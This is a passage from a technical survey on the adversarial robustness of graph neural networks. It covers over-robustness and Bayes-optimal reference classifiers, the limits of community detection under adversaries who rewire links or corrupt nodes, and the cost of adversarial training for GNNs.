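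If the reference is the Bayes classifier, minimising ordinary and adversarial error together provably yields a Bayes classifier. Under the older definition, which holds the original label fixed, the same conclusion holds only if the classes are far enough apart that no allowed change moves an item from one to another.

Gosch and colleagues applied the idea to graphs and defined a second kind of failure. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the original graph, $\hat G$ an altered graph within the attacker's budget, and $v$ the node to classify.

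| | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right on the original graph | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ |
| The right answer after the change | stays: $g(\hat G)_v = g(G)_v$ | changes: $g(\hat G)_v \ne g(G)_v$ |
| The model's answer after the change | changes: $f(\hat G)_v \ne g(G)_v$ | stays: $f(\hat G)_v = g(G)_v$ |

A model that labels every account "real" shows why both columns are useful. It has no adversarial examples on any graph, because its prediction never changes, but it is over-robust at every real account that an attacker can turn into a probable fake.

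Image researchers had already described the same failure. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes two errors a classifier can make, reacting to changes that don't matter and ignoring changes that do. It finds that the two errors trade off against each other when the budget is large enough to include changes that alter the true label. The edge-ignoring rule of the previous section is an extreme case of the second error, because it ignores every edge change, including those that should change its answer.

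### Three links that change the right answer

The log-odds formula for the CSBM shows exactly when the right answer changes. In one example, the link probabilities still imitate Cora, $K = 1$, and a new node has typical class 1 features, three neighbours in class 1 and one in class 0. Its features add 0.5 to the log-odds in favour of class 1, and its links add $(3-1)\times 1.44 = 2.88$. An attacker then links the node to members of class 0, one at a time.

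| Links added | Log-odds for class 1 | Probability of class 1 | A model that answers "class 1" is | A model that answers "class 0" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 97% | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1.94 | 87% | robust | fooled |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% | robust | fooled |
| 3 | −0.94 | 28% | over-robust | right |

The older definition also counts a model as fooled if it predicts "class 0" in the last row. The two definitions give the same result for every other row.

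Gosch and colleagues prove that no attack on the node's links can change the right answer in fewer steps. Removing a link to the node's own class shifts the log-odds by the same amount as adding a link to the other class, regardless of which members of the class the attacker picks. Deleting the node's three class 1 neighbours therefore also gives −0.94.

The number of steps varies from node to node. If the features favoured class 1 by one standard deviation more than is typical, the log-odds would start at 4.38, and three added links would leave them just above zero. A fixed budget of three links can therefore change the right answer for some nodes but not for others.

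### Why the Bayes classifier wins on both counts

Gosch and colleagues turn each definition into a loss. The adversarial loss is the probability that a newly added node has an adversarial example within the budget:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\substack{\hat G \in \Phi(G)\\ g(\hat G)_v = g(G)_v}} \Big\{\mathbf{1}[f(\hat G)_v \ne g(G)_v] - \mathbf{1}[f(G)_v \ne g(G)_v]\Big\}\right].$$

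Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers only altered graphs that leave the right answer unchanged. The second term is there so that a node the model misclassified from the start doesn't count as a successful attack. The over-robust loss, $L_{\text{over}}$, is the corresponding probability for over-robust examples. The task is then to choose, from a set $\mathcal H$ of available classifiers, one that minimises

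$$L(f) + \lambda\big(\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\big),$$

where $L(f)$ is the ordinary error rate and the weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, none of them negative, set the importance of robustness.

By the theorem, if $\mathcal H$ contains a Bayes classifier and the reference $g$ is one, then every minimiser of the combined loss is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Since no classifier is more accurate than a Bayes classifier, raising $\lambda$ for more robustness does not reduce accuracy under these conditions.

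1. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on graphs that occur with some positive probability. Its ordinary error is then strictly higher. Where the most probable label has a probability of 80%, for instance, choosing the other one raises the chance of error from 20% to 80%. This step assumes that exact ties have probability zero, as they do in the CSBM.
2. The adversarial loss of the Bayes classifier is zero. Its answers are the reference's answers, so it cannot change its answer while the reference keeps the old one.
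3. Its over-robust loss is zero too, because it cannot keep its answer when the reference changes.
4. Neither loss can be negative, since leaving the graph alone is always one of the attacker's options. The classifier from step 1 therefore has a higher ordinary error and at best an equal robustness loss, so it cannot be a minimiser.

Steps 2 and 3 require the two classifiers to agree on attacked graphs as well as natural ones. They do in the CSBM, because any pattern of links can arise naturally, however rarely. If an attacker could build graphs that the natural process never produces, those graphs would have no most probable label and the proof would not apply.

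This proof depends mostly on defining the right answer as whatever the Bayes classifier predicts, which means the classifier cannot be wrong. The result is still informative because it shows that the conflict in the previous section comes from holding labels fixed and not from the links between nodes.

Robustness in this sense does not guarantee accuracy. Gosch and colleagues consider a classifier that always picks the less probable of two labels. Adversarial and over-robust examples both require a correct answer on the original graph by definition, so this classifier has neither, and its robustness loss is zero. At $K = 1$, where the Bayes classifier is right 91.7% of the time, it would be right 8.3% of the time. The combined loss must therefore keep the ordinary error term to exclude such a classifier.

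### How often attacks change the right answer

The distinction would matter little if ordinary budgets rarely changed the right answer. To measure how often they do, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs for each of eight values of $K$. For each graph, they drew 1,000 new nodes, added them one at a time, and linked each to members of the other class until the budget ran out. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most probable label changed.

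| Budget (links) | $K = 0.1$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's own number of links | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The same plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At $K = 1$, adding three links to a node changes the correct class for nearly half of the nodes, and a budget of two more links than the node already has changes it for almost all of them. The problem nearly disappears at $K = 5$, where the features determine the class.

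The bottom row also shows how much the two definitions can differ. If labels are held fixed, the attack changes the Bayes classifier's answer at 99.4% of nodes at $K = 1$, so its worst-case accuracy would be below 1%. The same classifier has no adversarial examples when it is itself the reference. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) treats the same situation in independent data as a paradox, because the true distribution of labels is not the most robust model of itself under the usual robust error. The paper proposes a modified error that the true distribution minimizes.

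### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues then tested trained GNNs. For each node they counted how many edge changes the model withstood, divided by the node's number of links, and averaged the results. They repeated the count, this time including only changes that left the right answer intact. Over-robustness is the share of the first figure that the second doesn't explain:

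$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a model keeps predicting class 1 for the node in the worked example while an attacker adds four links. Only the first two links leave the correct class unchanged, so half of the model's apparent robustness at that node is over-robustness.

The main test used an attack that links each node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. The Bayes classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, so each of these links counts as evidence for the other class. A GCN uses the neighbours' features but not their labels, and averaging in a neighbour with similar features barely changes the result. With a budget equal to the node's number of links, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness at $K = 0.5$ was over-robustness. For a neural network that ignores edges, the share was 35.6%.

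Adding the known labels reduced the problem. Label propagation is an older method that spreads labels along edges by repeating the update

$$F^{t} = \alpha\,D^{-1/2}A\,D^{-1/2}F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $Y$ holds the known labels, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's number of links, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight neighbours receive. To combine it with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues filled the rows of $Y$ for unlabelled nodes with the GNN's own predictions. For the GCN at $K = 0.5$, this cut over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9%.

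These percentages depend heavily on the attack, as the results at $K = 0.5$ show.

| Attack | How it chooses links | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar features | nearest members of the other class | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| DICE | random members of the other class | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Nettack | search against a simplified GCN | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| GR-BCD | gradients of the model under attack | 7.6% | 1.9% |

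A strong attack tends to flip the model's prediction before the right answer changes, so it reveals less over-robustness. The 30.3% figure comes from an attack designed to expose over-robustness, and testing with GR-BCD would show about a quarter as much.

The choice of attack also affects comparisons between models. Under DICE, label propagation alone was clearly the least robust method by the older measure, but the most robust at $K = 0.5$ and below once the measure was corrected for changed labels. Under the strongest attacks, the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order. Adaptive attacks, which researchers already recommend for other reasons, thus remove much of the error from holding labels fixed.

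Label propagation also raised the GCN's clean accuracy at $K = 0.5$, from 71.5% to 86.1%, and it often improved robustness to changes that preserve the right answer. This fits the claim that accuracy and robustness are compatible. But the GCN began almost 19 points below the Bayes classifier's 90.3%, and a model that far from the optimum can often improve in several ways at once. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a model already close to the best possible accuracy.

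### Citation networks, where the right answer is unknown

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for a real graph, so over-robustness on real graphs is a conjecture. Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs of it in Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven subject classes. They added links from each test paper to similar papers in one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. Among papers that started with one link, the median paper kept its predicted class after gaining more than ten others. In the CSBM with $K$ up to 3, by contrast, a node's correct class changes, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node has links.

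They conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. Results with label propagation give this some support, since adding it made the GCN's predictions much easier to change but only lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%. The resistance it removed had evidently done little for accuracy on unaltered data.

Another possible explanation is that a paper's own text, which Cora-ML describes with 2,879 features, may be enough to determine its subject regardless of what it cites. The paper would then resemble a node at $K = 5$, where even a large budget rarely changes the right answer, and a model that did not change its prediction would be correct. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations without a reference classifier.

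Some researchers have tried to keep attacks meaningful by requiring them to preserve a statistic of the whole graph, such as how many nodes have each number of links. Gosch and colleagues show why this fails. If one link joins two nodes of class 0 and another joins two nodes of class 1, swapping an endpoint between them makes both links cross between the classes. Every node keeps its number of links, and repeating the swap can turn a graph of mostly same-class links into one of mostly cross-class links. In tests on a second type of artificial graph, a constraint of this kind made almost no difference to over-robustness. *AHSG* (2024) likewise concludes that neither budgets nor constraints on graph properties preserve a graph's meaning, and proposes attacks that try to preserve that meaning in the model's hidden layers.

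In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that the analysis by Gosch and colleagues works only on artificial graphs with a known optimal classifier and would be hard to extend to real ones. They also tested four statistical measures that researchers use to check whether an attack is noticeable. Attackers who took a measure into account lowered its score by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. They propose instead a model that learns to score how likely each edge is to be an attacker's, and it outperformed eleven competing methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. However, this score does not show whether the right label has changed, because even an obviously planted edge may leave a node's class clear.

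A more modest approach is to allow only changes with a clear meaning in the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) does this for trees that record how users share news articles. The attacker may only add accounts that retweet the article, which is like impersonating existing users. Extra retweets don't change whether a story is true, so the label plausibly stays the same. Graph transformers, which can pass information directly between distant nodes, were still extremely vulnerable. Many failures are therefore real, although correcting the definition removes some that were only apparent.

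### An optimum that training may not find

The theorem concerns one new node joining a graph whose other nodes all have known, genuine labels. It does not cover attackers who corrupt those labels or the whole graph, where other limits apply. Real graphs also tend to have few labels. When a node's neighbours are unlabelled, a Bayes classifier has to account for every possible combination of their classes, which makes it much harder to compute or to learn.

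The theorem also requires the set of available classifiers to contain a Bayes classifier, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs meet this condition. They may not, because the Bayes classifier, unlike an ordinary GNN, takes the known labels as input. If the set contains no Bayes classifier, the theorem does not apply. The most accurate model in the set may then differ from the most robust one, and raising $\lambda$ could reduce accuracy.

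Even when the set contains a perfect classifier, training may not find it. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by having networks count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles or rings of four nodes. An exact algorithm updated the true count after every edge change, so the right answer was always known. One of the networks they tested, I²-GNN, can provably count any pattern of four nodes. They trained it on 1,500 artificial graphs of 30 nodes each, then searched for edge changes that made it miscount.

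On a scale from 0, where no attack succeeds, to 1, where attacks succeed at every budget, I²-GNN scored 0.88 when counting rings of four nodes, and 0.76 when the attacker could make only changes that preserved the true count. For triangles, the corresponding scores were 0.20 and 0. The network can in principle count both shapes exactly, so its failures on rings came from training, not from a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

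A shortage of data can create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy even when the best possible classifier has both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) demonstrates this for curve fitting on independent data. Adding altered copies of the training examples, all with correct labels, can raise the error on unaltered data, because a curve that passes through the extra points may bend the wrong way elsewhere. In the linear case, recovering the lost accuracy requires additional unlabelled data, which a model trained in the ordinary way labels before the robust model trains on it.

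### Which label counts as right

The strongest objection is that a trade-off can return if the reference is not a Bayes classifier, as Suggala and colleagues themselves show. The example of Tsipras and colleagues illustrates how. For a typical item labelled +1, the one reliable feature adds $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ to the log-odds and the 100 weak features together add 18. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.6 changes the 18 to −18, and the total falls from 20.9 to −15.1.

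If the Bayes classifier is the reference, this attack changes the correct label, so changing the prediction to match is not an error, and robustness does not conflict with accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses the same kind of data but assumes that the true label depends on the reliable feature and that the weak features only happen to correlate with it. Under that assumption, the attack does not change the true label, so a classifier must either rely on the weak features and be fooled or avoid them and lose accuracy. Since both analyses use identical data, the data alone are not enough to determine which reference is appropriate.

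Much later work keeps the older definition. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) calls a model robust at a node if its predicted class stays the same on every allowed graph. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures worst-case error against the original label, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) counts any changed prediction as a successful attack because attackers cannot see the true labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) considers a stricter definition, under which a model is robust at a point only if it classifies every nearby example correctly. No classifier can meet this definition everywhere when classes overlap.

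For fake accounts, the appropriate definition depends on what the attacker has done. If a criminal has taken over a genuine account, the correct answer has changed, and a model should respond to the new links. Gosch and colleagues describe label propagation as a defence in this case, where attackers seize a clean account and try to stay undetected.

The case is different when a fraudster persuades real users to accept friend requests, because the account is still fake afterwards. The Bayes classifier may now favour "real", because most accounts with such friends are real, but that probability describes accounts whose links formed naturally. If that classifier were the reference, the fraudster's success would not count as an attack. The platform needs to label the account fake, so it still faces the loss of accuracy that comes from trusting links less.

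## The case that the accuracy cost is real but bounded

A fraudster's account stays fake whatever its links suggest, so a platform has to accept some loss of accuracy and needs to know how large that loss can be. Statisticians have partly answered this question for the simpler task of finding hidden communities in a graph from its links alone. Their limits apply to every algorithm, including any GNN that has neither informative features nor known labels.

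### When communities can be found at all

The two-community stochastic block model is the CSBM without features. It has $n$ nodes and links each pair with probability $a/n$ if they are in the same community and $b/n$ otherwise, with $a > b$. An algorithm is given the links and sorts the nodes into two groups. The links don't show which group is which community, so only the split is scored, and guessing gets about half the nodes right.

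Moitra, Perry and Wein (2016), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, describe the model with two numbers. The average number of links per node is $k = (a+b)/2$, and the noise $\varepsilon = b/(a+b)$ is the share of links that cross between communities. On very large graphs, some algorithm does better than guessing if

$$k(1-2\varepsilon)^2 > 1,$$

and otherwise none does. This boundary is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

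An algorithm without known labels has to combine weak evidence from far away. A neighbour shares a node's community with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so their labels have correlation $1-2\varepsilon$. At a distance of $R$ steps the correlation is $(1-2\varepsilon)^R$, but there are about $k^R$ nodes at that distance. Their combined signal is $k^R(1-2\varepsilon)^R$, and the chance variation in the sum is at least about $k^{R/2}$. If $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is below 1, the signal shrinks relative to the variation with every step.

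The artificial graphs that imitate Cora have 1,000 nodes, $a = 6.3$ and $b = 1.5$. This gives $k = 3.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.19$ and a value of 1.48, which is above the threshold of 1. If an adversary deletes about 106 random links within communities and adds 106 between them, the value falls to 1. Together these changes equal 11% of the 1,950 links. On a much larger graph with the same $a$ and $b$, the same proportion of changes would leave no algorithm better than guessing.

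Deleting nodes has a similar effect. Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* that removing a random share $\mu$ of the nodes lowers $k$ to $(1-\mu)k$ and leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. To bring the graph down to the threshold, an adversary would have to remove 32% of the nodes in the Cora-like graph, but only 5% in a graph that starts at 1.05 times the threshold. A small attack can therefore eliminate any accuracy above chance when the graph starts close to the threshold.

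### Helpful changes that do harm

Moitra and colleagues studied a monotone adversary, who knows the communities in a graph and may add any number of links within them and delete any number between them. These changes seem to help the algorithm because they make the communities more distinct, but they can make the communities impossible to find. For every $k > 1$, there is a noise level at which an algorithm can beat guessing on the original graph but no algorithm can after the adversary's changes.

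The proof needs only link deletions. The adversary finds a node with exactly two links, both to members of the other community, and cuts both. Before the cut, the node connected those two members by a path on which the label changed and then changed back.

Paths on which both links cross between communities are useful evidence, because their two ends belong to the same community. When $\varepsilon = 0.3$, neither link crosses on 49% of two-link paths, both cross on 9%, and exactly one crosses on 42%. The two ends therefore belong to the same community on 58% of paths. Once the adversary has deleted the 9%, this is true of only 49/91, or 54%, of the paths that remain. The graph also has fewer paths left to carry information, and the node that was cut off has no links to show which community it belongs to.

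Above $\varepsilon = 1/3$ the adversary has to leave some of these paths in place. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, deleting every such path would leave only paths whose ends match 43% of the time, so a surviving path would be evidence that its ends belong to different communities. Moitra and colleagues therefore let the adversary cut each such path with probability one quarter in this case. The ends of the surviving paths then match exactly half the time, so a path gives no information about whether its ends share a community.

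Algorithms that reach the threshold on random graphs count long walks through the graph, and many of those walks use the deleted paths. Semidefinite programming, a method for optimising over tables of numbers, holds up better. It assigns every pair of nodes a number $Z_{ij}$ between −1 and 1, which is high if the two seem to belong together, and maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{a+b}{2n}\right) Z_{ij}$$

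over tables $Z$ that are positive semidefinite, a condition that every table built from an actual labelling meets. In the table for the true communities, $Z_{ij}$ is 1 for pairs in the same community and −1 for the rest. Adding a link within a community therefore raises the true table's score by as much as any table's score can rise, and so does deleting a link between communities. The monotone adversary can never reduce the true table's lead over a rival.

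The method beats guessing against any monotone adversary if $a > 20$ and $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ exceeds a constant. The cost is therefore bounded, though the proven bounds are far apart. With the constants that Moitra and colleagues used, which they did not try to optimise, the method needs $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ to be about 20,000. Their explicit formula for the damage, also not optimised, rules out recovery at $k = 9$ only when $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is between 1 and roughly 1.000002.

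*Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) shows that an adversary who can make harmful changes to only a vanishing share of the links does not move the threshold. Above the threshold, efficient algorithms still beat guessing when the adversary alters a constant share of the links, provided that share is small enough.

### A voting rule that is worse on random data and safer under attack

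Moitra and colleagues also compared two simple voting rules on a broadcast tree, an idealised model of a node's surroundings. The root has a hidden label. Over many generations, each child copies its parent's label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the opposite one. An algorithm is given the tree and the labels of the last generation, and has to guess the root's label.

One rule estimates the root's label by a majority vote of the whole last generation. Recursive majority instead works upwards, estimating each parent's label from the estimates for its children until it reaches the root. The adversary may replace a child and everything below it wherever the child's label differs from its parent's.

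For a tree in which every node has three children, the rules beat guessing at the following noise levels.

| Rule | On random data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the last generation | below 21.1% | never |
| Recursive majority | below 16.7% | up to 11.1% |

The simple majority fails because the adversary ends up controlling most of the votes. At 5% noise, after 14 generations, fewer than half of the last generation descend from the root through an unbroken line of identical labels, and the adversary can rewrite the rest. Under recursive majority, a replaced branch has one vote out of three at its parent, however many descendants it contains.

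The accuracy lost to the attack can be calculated exactly here. At a noise level of 1/9, recursive majority finds the root's label 92.1% of the time on random data and 84.4% of the time against the strongest adversary. At any higher noise level, an adversary can make it fail almost every time on a deep tree.

### The error that corrupted nodes force on every algorithm

Beating guessing is a low bar, and later work asks how many nodes an algorithm gets wrong. Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, let the adversary choose a share $\eta$ of the nodes and rewire all their links at will, much as someone who controls a set of accounts could. They measure the strength of the communities by $C = (\sqrt a - \sqrt b)^2$. For two communities of about equal size and no adversary, the lowest achievable error is roughly $e^{-C/2}$ when $C$ is large. Their algorithm runs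 in polynomial time and has an expected error of at most

$$O(\eta) + e^{-\frac{C}{2}(1+o(1))},$$

apart from a term that is negligible on large graphs. Here $O(\eta)$ stands for at most a constant times $\eta$, and $o(1)$ for a correction that disappears as $C$ grows. The guarantee also holds if a monotone adversary makes unlimited changes to the rest of the graph.

No algorithm can avoid an error of order $\eta$. Suppose the adversary picks the nodes at random and gives them the usual number of links, but chooses their partners without regard to community. The graph then contains no information about where these nodes belong, so any algorithm gets about half of them wrong, which is an error of about $\eta/2$. The error from the attack therefore lies between about $\eta/2$ and some constant multiple of $\eta$.

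How much this matters depends on how accurate the algorithm would be without an adversary. The next table uses the leading term $e^{-C/2}$ for the error in that case and shows how many nodes an adversary must corrupt for $\eta/2$ to match it.

| $C$ | Error without an adversary | Corrupted share with the same effect | Nodes out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 27% | 27,000 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3,700 |
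| 12 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 500 |
| 16 | 0.034% | 0.067% | 67 |

Most errors would occur even without corrupted nodes if the communities are faint. When the communities are very clear, a few corrupted nodes account for most of the error, but the error remains small.

### Why voting among neighbours is not enough

The bound of order $\eta$ is an achievement because, under simpler methods, a few corrupted nodes spoil the labels of many honest ones. A rough labelling is usually refined by giving each node the label that most of its neighbours have. If $a = 900$ and $b = 729$, then $C = 9$ and the leading term for the error is 1.1%. An average node has 450 links to its own community and about 365 to the other. Suppose an adversary who controls 15% of the nodes redirects all their links to the opposite community, without changing how many links they have. An honest node then has about 382 links to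 its own community and 432 to the other, so the majority vote mislabels most nodes even if it starts from the correct labels.

Raising $a$ and $b$ while $C$ stays the same reduces the share of nodes that must be controlled to tip the average vote. With $a = 90{,}000$ and $b = 88{,}209$, $C$ is still 9, but controlling 1% of the nodes is enough. Liu and Moitra conclude that a rule which labels each node only from its neighbourhood cannot have a guarantee that depends on $C$ alone. A GNN with a fixed number of layers is such a rule.

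Their own algorithm checks how groups of nodes link to the rest of the graph. Links from a group of uncorrupted, correctly labelled nodes favour nodes with the same label, while links from a mislabelled group favour nodes with the opposite label. Starting from a rough labelling, the algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes to discount so that every sizeable group among the remaining nodes passes this check. Corrupted nodes cannot keep a mislabelled group from being detected, because the check also applies to groups that contain no corrupted nodes. The algorithm then flips the labels of the discounted nodes, most of which were wrong, and repeats until the error is close to the bound.

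With more than two communities, the guarantee weakens. For $r$ communities of equal size, efficient algorithms are believed to need a signal above $r^2$ to beat guessing. Liu and Moitra's algorithm needs a signal of order $r^{102}$, which for seven communities is about $10^{86}$. Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, reduced this to a constant times $r^2 \log r$, or about 95 times the constant for seven communities. The main term of their error is $e^{-C/r}$, the best possible rate. Corrupted nodes add at most $\eta$ times a polynomial in $r$ to this error, whereas they add only a multiple of $r\eta$ in Liu and Moitra's bound. The newer algorithm therefore works with a much weaker signal but may lose more accuracy for each corrupted node. Even without an adversary, it is unknown whether an efficient algorithm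 can reach the best rate without the factor $\log r$.

### Message passing that reaches the optimum

For two communities, the newest result removes most of the accuracy loss when the attack is small. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who adds or deletes up to $\eta n$ links of any kind. Everywhere above the threshold, and for any chosen margin, there is some positive $\eta$ at which the paper's algorithm comes within that margin of the best accuracy possible on the unaltered graph. The algorithm runs in nearly linear time. Earlier robust algorithms either were shown only to do better than guessing or approached the best possible accuracy only as the signal grew without limit.

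The algorithm relies on belief propagation, a form of message passing with a fixed formula in place of learned weights. Each node $u$ sends its neighbour $v$ a number between −1 and 1 that expresses its belief about its own community. It computes this number from the messages $m_w$ of its other neighbours:

$$m_{u\to v} = \frac{\prod_w (1+\lambda m_w) - \prod_w(1-\lambda m_w)}{\prod_w (1+\lambda m_w) + \prod_w(1-\lambda m_w)}, \qquad \lambda = 1-2\varepsilon.$$

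With $\lambda = 0.6$, one neighbour that certainly belongs to community 1 produces a message of 0.6, which means a probability of 80%. Two such neighbours produce 0.88, or 94%.

After $t$ rounds of messages, an altered link can affect only the nodes within about $t$ steps of it. There are roughly $k^t$ of these, or 243 when $k = 3$ and $t = 5$. To keep the affected share below 1%, the adversary could alter no more than about four links per 100,000 nodes. Hopkins and colleagues give no explicit value for $\eta$, but this estimate suggests it may have to be very small.

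Belief propagation may produce useless results if an adversary can choose even a vanishing share of its starting messages. Hopkins and colleagues therefore derive these messages from the whole graph, using an eigenvector of a matrix that records which links can follow one another on a walk that never turns straight back. Altered links can distort this eigenvector too, so the researchers estimate it with a semidefinite program. They had proved a version of the result for graphs with many links per node, and the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, extended it to every case above the threshold.

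### Two meanings of the true label

These losses in accuracy do not contradict the theorem by Gosch and colleagues that robustness and accuracy do not conflict, because the two results define errors differently. In community detection, the true label is the one the coin toss assigned, and it stays the same when the adversary alters the graph. In the theorem, the true label is the most probable one given the altered graph.

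Whether corrupted nodes force an error of $\eta/2$ on every algorithm depends on how a correct label is defined. Half of these nodes have links that happen to point to the wrong community. Following those links is an error if the correct label is the node's true community, but not if it is the most probable label. The second definition therefore removes the unavoidable error without changing the algorithm's answers.

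The two settings also differ in which labels the algorithm is given. Gosch and colleagues assume that when it classifies a node, it has the labels of all the others. A monotone adversary is then harmless, because every change it makes to the node's links raises the log-odds of the correct label. The damage that Moitra and colleagues found occurs only because the labels are hidden and the algorithm has to infer them along paths.

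Finally, the Bayes classifier in the theorem labels an altered graph as if it had arisen naturally. Liu and Moitra note that once an adversary has corrupted the graph, labels inferred this way may be no better than guesses at the hidden ones. A defender who expects corrupted nodes can discount suspicious groups, as their algorithm does. So a classifier can be perfectly robust by the theorem's standard and still predict the hidden labels very inaccurately.

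### How much of this applies to trained GNNs

The lower limits apply directly to a GNN without informative features or known labels, because its only useful input is the graph. It cannot beat the threshold or avoid the error of $\eta/2$. The upper limits do not transfer to GNNs, because they show only that semidefinite programs and carefully initialised belief propagation keep the accuracy loss small. Those algorithms are not trained on examples, and a trained GNN may do much worse.

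The guarantees also apply to very large graphs with strong signals. For the Cora-like graphs, $C$ is only 1.65, and the leading term $e^{-C/2}$ suggests an error of 44%. Yet the best classifier that knows the other nodes' labels misclassifies only about 10% of new nodes, even when the features are almost useless. In Liu and Moitra's full bound, the exponent $-C/2$ has a correction of order $\sqrt C \log C$. Even if its hidden constant were 1, the correction would be larger than the main term until $C$ reached about 75. Their algorithm also needs to know $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ in advance, or try many possible values.

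Features and known labels change the problem. If the features alone reveal the classes, nodes can be classified even when the graph is below the threshold. *Optimal Exact Recovery in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on the error of any algorithm given features and some known labels, and evaluates GCNs on the same task. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) measures how far a GCN falls short of Bayes-optimal accuracy on the CSBM. *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs* (2023) comes closest to connecting the theory with GNNs, by showing that a message-passing network can implement the best classifier based on a node's local neighborhood. All three results concern unaltered graphs.

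Theory that includes both a GNN and an attacker usually measures something other than accuracy. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how far edge changes move a network's embeddings (the numbers it computes for each node), taking the distribution of the features into account instead of assuming the worst case. However, the size of that movement does not determine whether the predicted class changes. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds only a few works with concrete statistical guarantees for GNNs even on unaltered random graphs, and the examples it describes concern linear GCNs.

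The argument about corrupted nodes also applies to graphs with features. At $K = 1$, an adversary who can make every node's links uninformative causes the 23.3-point loss calculated earlier. If the adversary can do this to only 5% of nodes, chosen at random, overall accuracy falls by 5% of 23.3, or about 1.2 points, because of errors at those nodes. Every algorithm, including a GNN, loses at least this much. The total loss may be higher because corrupted nodes can also cause errors at uncorrupted neighbours, and no known theorem limits that additional damage for a trained GNN.

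## How much accuracy trained defences give up in practice

No theorem limits how much accuracy a GNN loses when it is trained to be robust, so researchers measure the loss by training networks with and without a defence. The main defence borrowed from image classification is adversarial training, which trains the network on data that an attacker has already altered. On graphs, it usually raises or lowers clean accuracy by about two percentage points or less. This figure is easy to misread because it depends on what a study compares the defence with, and because a weak attack can make a useless defence appear to provide robustness with little loss of accuracy.

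### Training against an attacker

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)}\; \sum_{i \text{ labelled}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum selects the allowed graph $\hat G$ on which the current network has the highest loss $\ell$. The outer minimum selects the weights $\theta$ that do best on that graph. An exact solution is out of reach, so training alternates between the two:

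1. Start from the real graph and the network's current weights.
2. Give every candidate edge change a number between 0 and 1, and calculate how the loss responds to each number.
3. Move the numbers in the direction that raises the loss, then shrink them until their total fits the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $k$ times, then convert the numbers into actual additions and deletions.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph, and return to step 1.

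Step 2 needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, roughly the work of an ordinary training step. Each round therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as usual. Gosch and colleagues leave the graph unaltered for the first 10 rounds, so with 200 rounds in total and $k = 20$, training takes $10 + 190 \times 21 = 4{,}000$ forward-and-backward passes instead of 200. The attack has to start again in every round because the weights have changed. SepAT, the closed-form method described earlier, avoids this loop, but only for changes to features.

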